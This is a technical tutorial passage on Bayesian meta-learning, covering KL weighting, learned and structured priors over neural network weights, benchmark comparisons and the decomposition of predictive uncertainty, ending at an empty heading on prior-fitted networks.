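The spread of the outputs matters because the effect of a weight's variance depends on the scale of the features. With 256 features of size 1, even a small variance of 0.001 on every weight gives a class score a standard deviation of about 0.5. Together, the measurements distinguish the three failures.

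| Failure | Spread of outputs | Effect of swapping the context set | Fit to meta-training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance collapse | Near zero | Large | Good |
| Collapse to the prior | As wide as under the prior | None | Poor |
| Memorisation | Varies | Little or none | Good, but poor on new tasks |

Then proceed as follows, assuming an objective that contains the ELBO:

1. Start with $\beta=1$ and a sum over examples in the likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over $n$ examples without also dividing the KL by $n$ secretly multiplies $\beta$ by $n$.
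2. If swapping the context set changes nothing, look at the fit to the meta-training tasks. If it is good, shuffle the labels or penalise the shared weights, trying factors from $10^{-6}$ to 1 in powers of ten, as Yin and colleagues did.
3. If the fit is poor and the KL is near zero, anneal $\beta$ from 0 to 1. If the KL falls back to zero afterwards, reduce the number of uncertain weights or change the prior.
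4. Only then try $\beta=0.3$, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. If the variance is collapsing instead, first increase the number of samples per task, and then try 3 and 10.
5. For an objective like SAMOVAR's, start from $K/(Nd)$, try half and double that value, and remember that raising $\beta$ narrows the distribution.
6. Compare settings by the log predictive density on held-out tasks. The training objective won't do, because its scale changes with $\beta$. With cyclical annealing, compare only checkpoints from the same point in the cycle.

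A run should stop when the held-out density has fallen for several checks in a row, even if accuracy is still rising, because this pattern usually means the model is becoming overconfident. The search should stop when neither doubling nor halving $\beta$ improves the density by more than its standard error across tasks. If several values tie under an ELBO-based objective, the one closest to 1 is preferable because its posterior stays closest to the one implied by the stated prior and likelihood.

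## Choosing or learning the prior over weights

How useful a full-strength KL penalty is depends on the prior it pulls the posterior towards. Choosing that prior is hard because people usually know more about the predictor's outputs (for example, that rainfall is never negative) than about its individual weights. A prior over weights gets its meaning from the functions the predictor computes with weights drawn from that prior.

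### What the default prior implies

The earlier predictor has one input and 50 hidden ReLU units. If we leave out its output bias and give every weight and hidden bias a standard normal prior, its output at $x$ has mean 0 and variance $50(1+x^2)/2$. At $x=2$ the output's standard deviation is 11.2. With 5,000 hidden units and the same priors, it would be 112.

The usual default avoids this by giving every weight a mean of 0 and a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer. With the hidden biases unchanged, the output's standard deviation at $x=2$ is then 1.58 at any width.

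Scaling controls the size of the functions but not their shape. In a wide layer, the output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is a **Gaussian process**. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs depends on the average product of the hidden activations, and with very many units this average is almost the same for every draw from the prior. The data can then hardly change which inputs the network treats as similar. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore object that the default prior prevents the network from learning features, which is the main reason for using a deep network.

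A Gaussian process also describes some simple functions badly. For example, if the right function jumps between −1 and 1, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts less than 10 per cent of its probability within 0.1 of either value. Some researchers put the prior directly on functions instead of weights, but they mostly choose a Gaussian process, which has the same limitation.

### Structured Gaussian priors

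Correlations between weights give the designer some control over the shape of the network's functions. A hidden ReLU unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, which has a kink at $x=-b/w$. If $w$ and $b$ are independent standard normals, half of all kinks fall between −1 and 1. If the prior instead sets $b=-w$, every kink falls at $x=1$, although $w$ and $b$ each still have a standard normal distribution.

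Rochussen and Fortuin work out which structures fit their amortised linear layer. The table gives the number of means and distinct covariance entries for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 units.

| Prior | Numbers to set or learn | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 8,192 | The prior covariance is trivial to invert |
| Matrix Gaussian (one covariance across inputs, one across units) | 8,256 | The encoder can no longer give unreliable examples less influence |
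| Correlated within each unit | 137,216 | One 64 × 64 prior covariance to invert per unit |
| Correlated within the layer | 8,394,752 | Computation grows with the sixth power of width |
| Correlated across the network | More still | Each layer's prior depends on the weights sampled for earlier layers |

The matrix Gaussian has the advantage of very few parameters, but it would move the noise levels of the pseudo-observations from the encoder into the prior, and the encoder needs them to reweight examples. Rochussen and Fortuin's main design uses correlations within each unit. Setting the prior's 137,216 numbers by hand would be impractical, so a prior of this kind has to come from data.

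### A shared prior with a few gradient steps per task

Other tasks can supply the missing knowledge. In the one-weight example, suppose earlier tasks had slopes clustered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\mathcal N(1,0.2^2)$ as the prior, the single point $(1,\,0.8)$ gives a posterior with mean 0.97 and standard deviation 0.19, compared with 0.64 and 0.447 under the standard normal prior.

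Learning a prior usually means choosing its parameters $\theta$ to maximise the log evidence, or the ELBO, averaged over tasks. This is called empirical Bayes. Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they tried it with a single dataset, but many tasks provide evidence about how the right weights vary from task to task.

Ravi and Beatson (2019), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, give every weight a prior mean and variance that all tasks share. They also place a **hyper-prior** on $\theta$, which is a distribution over the parameters of the prior. It is a standard normal for each mean and a gamma distribution for each precision. They have no encoder. Each training step works as follows:

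1. Start the task's posterior at the shared prior.
2. Take five gradient steps on the ELBO of the context set, with the prior held fixed. This is a short run of Bayes by Backprop.
3. Score the resulting posterior on all the task's examples, both context and target, and add its KL from the prior.
4. Backpropagate through the five steps and update the prior's means and variances.

The loss over all tasks is

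$$\sum_j\Big(-\mathbb E_{q_\theta(w\mid D_{c,j})}\left[\log p(D_j\mid w)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left[q_\theta(w\mid D_{c,j})\,\|\,p(w\mid\theta)\right]\Big)-\log p(\theta).$$

In the few-shot experiments, the method adapts to each new task with ten gradient steps. It counts as amortised because the tasks share a starting point from which a few steps are enough. That starting point is also the prior, so the system needs only one set of means and variances. Ravi and Beatson found no apparent harm in using the same set for both.

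The last term of the loss appears only once, however many tasks there are, so its influence per task shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With the settings for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the hyper-prior favours a variance of 0.2. Shrinking one weight's prior standard deviation to 0.01 adds about 1,990 nats to the loss. That is a heavy penalty of 199 nats per task with ten tasks, but with a million tasks it is 0.002 nats per task and has almost no effect.

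The learned variances show which weights the tasks can share. On CIFAR-100, many filters in the first layer had prior standard deviations close to 0, and the values rose in later layers. VERSA shares the feature extractor by design, whereas this method can learn from the tasks which weights to share.

#### Calibration and exploration

With one example per class, Ravi and Beatson's method was slightly less accurate than MAML, scoring 49.5 per cent against 51.6 on five-class CIFAR-100 tasks and 45.0 against 47.0 on miniImageNet. It was better calibrated than MAML and a probabilistic version of MAML on every benchmark tested, and it made fewer confident predictions on images from classes outside the task. Ravi and Beatson had to reduce the weight of the KL term in these experiments, so the predictions did not come from the ordinary posterior at $\beta=1$.

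They also tested the uncertainty on the wheel bandit, a problem where it affects decisions. An agent sees a point in a unit circle and picks one of five actions. Within radius $\delta$ of the centre, the best action gives a reward of about 1.2 and the others about 1. In the outer ring, one action gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. At $\delta=0.99$ the ring covers only 2 per cent of the circle, so an agent that never explores can easily miss the large reward.

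The agent used Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the posterior at each step and takes the action that looks best under those weights. Greater uncertainty therefore leads to more exploration. The table gives the reward lost relative to perfect play, as a percentage of the reward lost by choosing at random.

| $\delta$ | MAML, 2,000 steps | Learned prior, 2,000 steps | MAML, 80,000 steps | Learned prior, 80,000 steps |
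|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 6.08 | 3.51 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 55.53 | 35.04 | 9.81 | 4.66 |

The advantage is largest where exploration matters most, which suggests that the posterior was uncertain in useful places. But the MAML agent always took the action it currently rated best, so part of the gain may come from exploring at all. A MAML agent with some random exploration would have been a fairer baseline.

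#### Low-rank adapters in a language model

*Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) extends the method to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Four pairs of LoRA matrices produce the means and variances of the shared prior and of the task's posterior. Peak memory was only 7.6 per cent higher than for ordinary LoRA.

They trained on 34 text classification tasks and tested on 15 others. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 75.2 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for ordinary LoRA. Expected calibration error fell from 0.318 to 0.262, which still leaves an average gap of 26 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But when the prompt contained worked examples, the method's calibration error on legal questions with the same model was 0.285, higher than the 0.265 of a baseline without the learned prior.

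The results depended on a tiny KL weight.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 0.395 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 70.4 | 0.289 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 75.2 | 0.262 |
| $10^{-16}$ | 60.6 | 0.395 |

The KL adds up over the weights, as it did for the predictor with 10,000 weights, so a billion weights at 0.05 nats each would give a total of 50 million nats. Multiplying by $10^{-8}$ reduces that to 0.5, but the width of a posterior tempered this strongly no longer measures uncertainty under the stated prior. Zhang and colleagues also drew only one weight sample at test time, so their predictions did not average over the posterior. The learned prior seems to act mainly as a regulariser here.

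### Regularising the prior when tasks are few

A prior with thousands of parameters can overfit a handful of tasks, just as a network can overfit a handful of examples. *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with PAC-Bayesian theory, which upper-bounds the error on unseen data with a chosen probability. Its bound for a new task adds the error on the training tasks, the KL of each task's posterior from the prior, and a further KL that penalises learned priors for departing from the hyper-prior. The last penalty shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

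The best distribution over priors under this bound has a closed form, up to a normalising constant. For $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each, and the settings that the paper uses for Gaussian processes, it is

$$\mathcal Q(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(D_j\mid\theta)\Big).$$

Bayes' rule would have 1 in place of $1/(m+1)$, so with 20 examples per task, the hyper-prior counts 21 times as heavily relative to the data as it would under Bayes' rule. The sum still grows with the number of tasks, so with enough tasks the data outweigh the hyper-prior.

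For neural networks, PACOH, by Rothfuss and colleagues, keeps several candidate priors, each with an independent Gaussian for every weight. It estimates a task's log evidence by drawing weights from the prior, so training doesn't need a posterior for each task, and memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks. PACOH learns only the prior, so a new task still needs its own inference.

The table shows how a network with a default prior, a neural process and PACOH perform on new tasks. Each cell gives the root mean squared error and then the calibration error, which measures how far the stated confidence levels are from the observed frequencies.

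| Data | Default prior | Neural process | PACOH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (Cauchy) | 0.327, 0.055 | 0.224, 0.057 | 0.195, 0.046 |
| Free-electron laser | 0.529, 0.085 | 0.471, 0.131 | 0.372, 0.027 |
| Patients' coma scores | 2.664, 0.277 | 2.056, 0.299 | 1.561, 0.267 |
| Patients' hematocrit | 3.938, 0.307 | 2.594, 0.319 | 2.405, 0.302 |
| Temperature sensors | 0.109, 0.179 | 0.079, 0.210 | 0.043, 0.067 |

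The neural process was more accurate but worse calibrated than the default network on all five problems. Learning from other tasks can therefore improve predictions while making the uncertainty estimates worse, and a developer who measures only error would miss the harm.

These models differ in more than their priors, so a pair of Gaussian process models gives a cleaner test. Both learn from the evidence of the training tasks, but only one has a hyper-prior. Adding the hyper-prior lowered the calibration error on all five problems, from 0.096 to 0.038 on the laser data, and lowered the prediction error on four. Without it, the model did much better on its training tasks than on new ones, especially with fewer than 100 tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues report useful gains from as few as five tasks. Even so, an ordinary Gaussian process with no learned prior was better calibrated on the hematocrit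 data (0.277 against 0.296).

### What a learned prior can represent

Rochussen and Fortuin consider hyper-priors restrictive, so they learn the prior without one by training it together with the encoder on PP-AVI. To find out whether a Gaussian over weights can describe realistic functions at all, they generated 100,000 datasets from each of four sources: sawtooth waves, step functions, draws from a default network prior, and synthetic ECG traces with a single heartbeat. The predictor had two hidden layers of 64 units.

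They then drew functions from each learned prior and, judging by eye, found them almost indistinguishable from the real ones. For handwritten digits, each of 60,000 images was a task, with pixel coordinates as inputs and brightness as the label. Many samples from that prior were recognisable digits. Matching the activation function to the data helped noticeably, with ReLU used for the sawtooth waves and tanh for the steps.

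A Gaussian prior over weights can produce functions that are far from Gaussian, even with a single hidden unit. If the predictor is $\tanh(wx+b)$, with $w$ fixed near 50 and $b$ drawn from $\mathcal N(0,50^2)$, every sample is almost exactly a step from −1 to 1 whose position is roughly standard normal. The Gaussian process limit does not apply here because the prior uses one large weight instead of many small ones.

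### Whether inference still matters under a good prior

If a prior is good enough, even a crude posterior might predict well. To test this, Rochussen and Fortuin ran six inference methods with both a default and a learned prior:

- mean-field inference;
- the inducing-point method of Ober and Aitchison;
- their own layer-by-layer posterior;
- Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo;
- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent visits late in training.

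The experiments used 16 test datasets from each of four sources. Three sources were synthetic: smooth random curves, steps and sawtooth waves. The fourth was rainfall over central Europe from the ERA5 weather records for 2010 to 2019. Each of the roughly 7,300 rainfall tasks was a map for a single time, and the predictor had to infer rainfall from longitude, latitude and air temperature. The test maps had no context points in Switzerland, so predictions there relied heavily on the prior.

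Samples from the default prior included negative rainfall and followed the Alpine temperature pattern too closely. Samples from the learned prior were non-negative and left much of the map dry, as real rainfall does.

Rochussen and Fortuin conclude that a learned prior almost always improves predictions, whichever inference method is used. They also conclude that the quality of inference still matters, because the methods continued to differ considerably under the learned prior. This makes sense in theory, because even with the right prior and noise model, only the exact posterior is sure to give the best predictions on average.

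The comparison was fair in that the layer-by-layer method trained a new encoder on each test dataset, with the prior held fixed, and so had no head start from meta-training. The learned prior may still suit this method better than it suits the others, because it was trained alongside an encoder of the same design. The test tasks also came from the same sources as the training tasks, so the comparison did not test how a learned prior behaves when the source changes.

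### Fixing part of the prior

Most neural processes use the same parameters for inference and for their implicit prior, so restricting one restricts the other. The amortised linear layer has separate parameters for the two. Rochussen and Fortuin use this separation to train only part of the prior and leave the rest at the default, while the encoder stays fully trainable. They make the weights' priors trainable in order, starting from the first layer.

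They tried this on two problems with very few tasks. The first was to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. Males and females were the two training tasks, and infants were the test task. The second was to use gene activity to predict how specialised a mouse bone marrow cell is. It had ten training tasks of 9 to 373 cells each.

Training 80% of the prior worked best on the abalone data, and training 50% worked best on the cell data. Both partly trained priors beat three neural processes and standard Bayesian neural networks trained only on the test task. The fully trained prior clearly overfitted on the abalone data.

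The abalone problem favoured the larger trainable share even though it had only two tasks, but the two results are more alike when compared by layer. In the abalone predictor, 0.8 of the weights covers the first two layers of weights and more than half of the third. In the cell predictor, which is deeper and has more inputs, 0.5 covers almost exactly the first two layers. Both leave the final layer at the default, which fits Ravi and Beatson's finding that tasks agree most about the early layers. However, each problem had a single test task, and the best share was identified from that task's results, so a developer should expect a smaller gain when choosing the share in advance.

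### A linearised network and a mixture of priors

Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, avoid approximate inference by simplifying the predictor. Their method, LUMA, replaces the network with its linear approximation around a learned weight setting $w_0$:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+J(x)\,(w-w_0),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. With a Gaussian prior on $w-w_0$ and Gaussian noise, the posterior and the evidence have exact formulas, as in the one-weight example. To keep the prior covariance small, LUMA allows variation only along a few directions in weight space, chosen because they affect the predictions most. The experiments with small networks used ten.

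This restricted prior needs little data. After training on ten sine-wave tasks, LUMA had a mean squared error of 0.020 on new waves with five context points, compared with 1.98 for a conditional neural process.

LUMA can also learn a mixture of several Gaussian priors. For a new task, it picks the Gaussian that gives the context set the highest evidence. Park and colleagues tested this on a mixture of sine waves and straight lines.

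| Method | Error, 5 context points | Error, 10 context points |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | 0.1402 | 0.0311 |
| LUMA, one prior | 0.0454 | 0.0027 |
| LUMA, mixture of two | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |

Rochussen and Fortuin say their results suggest that a mixture is unnecessary. The two findings are compatible because they concern different predictors. A linear function of Gaussian weights is always Gaussian, so a linearised network with one prior cannot represent two distinct families of functions, but a nonlinear predictor can, as the single tanh unit and the digits show. Rochussen and Fortuin did not compare a single prior with a mixture, though, so a mixture might still be easier to train. Park and colleagues gave LUMA the correct number of families, which a developer would usually have to guess.

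The exact evidence can also help detect unfamiliar kinds of task, because a context set with very low evidence under every prior probably comes from one. With five context points, LUMA used this to separate unfamiliar quadratic curves from sines and lines almost perfectly, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the conditional neural process scored 0.509. LUMA's main limitation is that it handles only regression.

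### Choosing by the number of tasks

The boundaries in this table are rough, since they rest on a few small problems.

| Tasks available | Prior to start with |
|---|---|
| One | The default, scaled to layer width. Plot sampled functions and adjust the variances if they look wrong. |
| Two to ten | Learned for the early layers and default for the rest, or fully learned with a strong hyper-prior. For regression, a linearised network with a low-rank prior is another option. |
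| Ten to a hundred | Learned means and variances for all weights, with a hyper-prior. |
| Hundreds or more | Fully learned, with correlations within each unit if the predictor is narrow enough. |

With few tasks, the safest way to compare these options is to leave out one task at a time, learn the prior from the others, and measure the log predictive density on the held-out task. If the tasks fall into distinct families, a mixture prior is worth trying for a linearised predictor or an uncertain last layer, where the outputs are linear in the random weights.

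### Recognising an overfitted prior

Suppose the true slopes in the one-weight example vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only two training tasks are available, with slopes 0.95 and 1.05. The best-fitting prior then has a standard deviation of just 0.05. Two random slopes would be at least this close together about 28 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for a new task with a true slope of 0.6 and two points exactly on the line, at inputs 1 and 2.

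| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior s.d. | Distance from the truth, in s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, $\mathcal N(0,1)$ | 0.571 | 0.218 | 0.1 |
| True spread, $\mathcal N(1,0.2^2)$ | 0.822 | 0.149 | 1.5 |
| Overfitted, $\mathcal N(1,0.05^2)$ | 0.981 | 0.049 | 7.8 |

The overfitted prior almost ignores the new data and reports the smallest uncertainty. In a real system, the same problem shows up in several ways:

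- The log predictive density is much better on the training tasks than on held-out tasks, and the gap narrows when more tasks are added.
- Calibration on held-out tasks is worse than with the default prior, even if the error is lower.
- Many prior variances are close to zero in the later layers, where tasks normally differ.
- Extra context examples barely change the predictions on a new task, although the predictions are wrong.

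The last symptom also occurs when the encoder collapses to the prior or memorises its training tasks. To distinguish these causes from a narrow prior, one can double every standard deviation in the prior and recompute the posterior on held-out tasks. If the log predictive density improves, the prior was too narrow. This check needs no retraining because the amortised linear layer uses the prior directly in its regression formulas.

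## Turning sampled weights into predictions and uncertainty

With a trained encoder and prior, a new task needs no further training. The system predicts its labels in four steps:

1. Run the encoder once on the context set and store its output.
2. Draw $K$ weight settings from the resulting distribution.
3. Run the predictor on every test input with each setting.
4. For each test input, average the $K$ predicted distributions.

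With the amortised linear layer, the stored output consists of the pseudo-observations and noise levels, and every new weight sample repeats the regressions.

The last step averages the predicted probabilities rather than the weights. In the earlier predictor $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, the settings $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both compute $|x|$, but their average, $(0,0)$, predicts zero everywhere. Even when the posterior has a single peak, predictions from the mean weights can be overconfident. At an input of 5, the one-weight classifier in the comparison of ways to use the test input gave a probability of 0.99 with its mean weight, but 0.83 when the probabilities were averaged.

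### Splitting the variance in regression

Suppose sample $k$ predicts a mean $f_k$ and a noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ at some test input, and let $\bar f$ be the average of the means. The law of total variance splits the variance of the label into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{noise}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1{K-1}\sum_k(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{weights}}.$$

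The noise part is called **aleatoric** uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. The other part is **epistemic** uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights.

In the one-weight example, the posterior has mean 0.990 and variance $1/21$. At $x=3$ the prediction has mean $3\times0.990=2.97$. Uncertainty in the weight contributes a variance of $9/21=0.43$ and the noise contributes 0.25, so the total variance is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.82. The central 95 per cent interval runs from 1.36 to 4.59. One more labelled example at $x=3$ would raise the posterior precision from 21 to 57 and reduce the weight's contribution to 0.16, but the noise variance would stay at 0.25.

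### Splitting the entropy in classification

Classification usually measures uncertainty by entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. For two classes it reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats at 50:50. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the split for a finite set of sampled predictors:

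$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_kH(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{KL}[p_k\,\|\,\bar p]}_{\text{epistemic}},\qquad \bar p=\frac1K\sum_kp_k.$$

The epistemic part estimates the **mutual information** between the label and the weights, which is how much learning one would reduce uncertainty about the other, on average. The estimate is zero when all the sampled predictors give the same probabilities.

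In the first table, five sampled predictors agree that the answer is a coin toss.

| Sampled predictor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction is also 0.693, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second table, the predictors are each almost certain but disagree about the class.

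| Sampled predictor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.598 |
| Entropy | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.674, nearly as high as before, but 0.618 of that is now epistemic. A user who saw only the averaged probabilities, 50 and 60 per cent, could not tell that more data would help in the second case but not in the first.

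### Where the split misleads

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the input features. If temperature changes caused the label noise in the one-weight example, the noise would be irreducible for a predictor that did not receive the temperature as an input, but partly predictable for one that did.

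The epistemic part also covers only uncertainty within the chosen model. In the one-weight example, the posterior precision is $1+4\sum_ix_i^2$, which doesn't depend on the labels. If the second label were $-50$ instead of 2.2, no straight line through the origin would fit both points, but the weight's standard deviation would still be 0.218.

When epistemic uncertainty is high, the aleatoric figure is unreliable too. The aleatoric uncertainty of 0.056 in the second classification table is an average over five predictors that contradict each other, and at least two of them must be badly wrong. The low value therefore doesn't show that the labels are almost free of noise. Wimmer and colleagues stress that such an average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true label noise.

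They also object to mutual information as a measure of ignorance. Suppose we know nothing about the probability of class 1 and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The mutual information is then 0.193 nats. If we know that the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1, but not which, it rises to 0.693, although we have ruled out almost every possibility. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead splits the variance of each class label, taking the average of $p(1-p)$ as aleatoric and the variance of $p$ as epistemic. It reports that this avoids the known defects of mutual information, but the variance of $p$ shares this one, rising from 0.083 in the first case to 0.25 in the second.

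The variance of two predicted probabilities depends only on the difference between them. Predictions of 0.40 and 0.60 therefore have the same variance as predictions of 0.01 and 0.21, but the mutual information is about three times as high for the second pair. Which measure is better depends on the use. For example, a doctor may well care more about whether a risk is 1 or 21 per cent than whether it is 40 or 60 per cent.

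In regression, epistemic variance can be zero even when the sampled predictors disagree. Suppose one predicts a label near 0 and another predicts either $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so the epistemic variance is zero. Mutual information detects this disagreement, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures roughly match when every sampled predictor outputs a nearly Gaussian distribution with about the same variance. Variance is therefore enough for the common design with fixed Gaussian noise.

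The quality of $q$ limits the accuracy of every version of the split. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, compared several ways of fitting a mean-field posterior against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. One alternative to the ELBO produced a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but ordinary variational inference did not. They fitted each dataset separately, but an encoder trained on the ELBO minimises the same divergence as ordinary variational inference, so its split may be unreliable too.

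### What a shared weight sample adds

Each weight sample defines a whole function, so using the same sample for every test input gives mutually consistent predictions. When Rochussen and Fortuin gave their system a few pixels of a handwritten digit, different samples completed the image as different digits. Averaging the samples pixel by pixel would blur these digits together. Because each sample defines a function of the pixel coordinates, the system could also draw digits on a 100 × 100 grid after training on 28 × 28 images.

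A shared sample also preserves the correlations between errors, which matter for comparing two predictions as well as for adding them. In the one-weight example, the expected noise-free output is 0.99 higher at $x=4$ than at $x=3$. Under a shared weight, the standard deviation of this difference is only 0.218, so the output is almost certainly higher at $x=4$. If the system drew separate weights for the two inputs, the uncertainty at each input would be the same, but the standard deviation of the difference would be 1.09 and the probability that the output is higher at $x=4$ would fall to 82 per cent.

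These joint predictions are also consistent, as long as the predictor processes each test input separately. Simulating labels requires adding independent noise at each input, because only the error from the weights is shared across inputs.

### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on the quantity being estimated. The middle columns of the table use the one-weight example at $x=3$, and the last column uses a posterior that puts 5 per cent of its probability on a distinct kind of solution.

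| Samples | Standard error of the predicted mean | Typical error in the weights' variance | Chance of missing the 5 per cent solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 71% | 77% |
| 32 | 0.12 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 4% | Practically zero |

A few dozen samples give a reasonable mean prediction, but estimating epistemic uncertainty takes more. Wimmer and colleagues warn that small ensembles miss low-probability regions, which affects the epistemic estimate in particular. Too few samples make the mutual information estimate too low on average. If half the posterior mass is on networks that assign probability 1 to class 1, and the other half on networks that assign probability 1 to class 2, two samples will agree half the time and give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate will be half the true value.

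Rochussen and Fortuin drew 1,000 samples from each variational posterior for evaluation, far more than they used in training. A developer can start with 100 and keep doubling the number until the decisions no longer change. More samples reduce the sampling error but can't correct a poor posterior.

### Whether to model the weights at all

Sampling weights is one of several ways to get a predictive distribution from a context set. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal and colleagues sort amortised methods by what they infer from the task's data:

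- *Parametric* methods infer the parameters of a fixed predictor. The encoders in the preceding sections belong here.
- *Explicit* methods infer a compact description of the task and also train the network that uses it.
- *Implicit* methods train one network that reads the context set together with the test input and outputs the prediction.

#### Neural processes

A neural process with a latent variable is an explicit method. Its encoder outputs a distribution over a vector $z$, and a second network, the decoder, computes the prediction from $z$ and the test input. All tasks share the decoder's weights. Using one sample of $z$ for every test input gives a coherent function, just as using one sample of weights does, and the same formulas split the uncertainty.

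The vector $z$ can be much shorter than a list of weights, so inference takes far less computation for a wide predictor. Inferring $z$ also avoids the problem of interchangeable hidden units, since the decoder's units have fixed roles. But $z$ has no meaning apart from the decoder. Mittal and colleagues note that the encoder and decoder depend on each other while both are still changing, which complicates training.

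Rochussen and Fortuin describe their system as a neural process whose latent variable is the decoder's weights. Because the latent variable is the weights, they could test the posterior against standard Bayesian methods for the same network and fix the prior on some layers when tasks were scarce. A developer who has many tasks and needs neither of these abilities has less reason to use a posterior over weights.

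Conditional neural processes have no random latent variable and predict a separate distribution for each test input, so their standard output contains no correlations between errors. Users can introduce correlations by sampling one label, adding it to the context set and predicting the next label. Rochussen and Fortuin used this scheme for one of their baselines, but noted that it makes the joint predictions inconsistent.

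#### Prior-fitted networks

Prior-fitted networks are usually implicit methods that train only on simulated datasets. Each training step draws a dataset from a simulator, hides one label, and trains the network to predict it from the remaining examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\left[-\log q_\theta(y_*\mid x_*,D)\right].$$

The simulator takes the place of the prior. To imitate a Bayesian neural network, it draws weights from a prior, runs the predictor on random inputs and records the labels. The prior-fitted network neither receives those weights nor outputs any, but its loss is lowest when its output equals the exact posterior predictive. For the one-weight example at $x=3$, an ideal prior-fitted network would directly output a Gaussian with mean 2.97 and variance 0.68.

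In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks will come to dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. Their main reason is that computing power is growing faster than the supply of real data in many fields, and simulated data make it possible to use that power to improve predictions. They also point out that the method only requires being able to sample datasets. The simulator can therefore vary the network's architecture from one dataset to the next, which would be very awkward for a posterior over weights.

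Their leading example is TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tabular data. Its simulator generates random causal graphs and takes the features and labels from random nodes. Müller and colleagues report that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, the 2025 version did better in 5 seconds than any baseline with 4 hours of tuning. The one-time pre-training took 2,700 GPU hours.

Müller and colleagues also consider the objections that traditional methods give access to the weights or other hidden variables, and that Markov chain Monte Carlo converges to the right answer given enough computation. They accept that traditional methods still dominate Bayesian inference in general, but don't expect this to last for prediction. They also address the objection that attention becomes too slow on large datasets, replying that other Bayesian methods usually scale even worse and that some forms of attention need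 less computation. They concede that very large problems such as language modelling will probably remain better suited to non-Bayesian methods.

Their own experiments show that the approximation can fail on very simple problems. They trained a network to predict coin flips and gave it contexts in which every flip was heads. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the probability of another head should be 0.67 after one head and 0.92 after ten. The network couldn't learn this kind of update, because its attention layers average over the examples and ten identical examples have the same average as one. TabPFN works around the problem by adding random noise features.

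Another small test repeatedly sampled labels from a network's own predictions and added them to its context. Exact Bayesian predictions would stay the same on average, but the network's standard deviation shrank slightly over the first few steps and then stabilised.

The lack of weight samples is a more basic limitation for users who care about epistemic uncertainty. In the two classification tables, a perfect prior-fitted network would output 50 and 60 per cent, which would not reveal how the cases differ in epistemic uncertainty. One way to recover this difference is to add a hypothetical label of class 1 at the test input and predict again. Exact Bayesian prediction would stay at 50 per cent in the first case but jump from 60 to 98 per cent in the second, because the label would almost rule out two of the five predictors. This method takes extra passes and relies on the network updating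 correctly. Standard prior-fitted networks also treat each test input separately, so they don't show how errors at different inputs are correlated.

The two approaches overlap. Müller and colleagues observe that when TabPFN stores its processed training set to answer later queries faster, it is in effect a hypernetwork that has generated the weights of another transformer. But that transformer is a single predictor, not a sample from a posterior.

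#### A distribution or a single estimate

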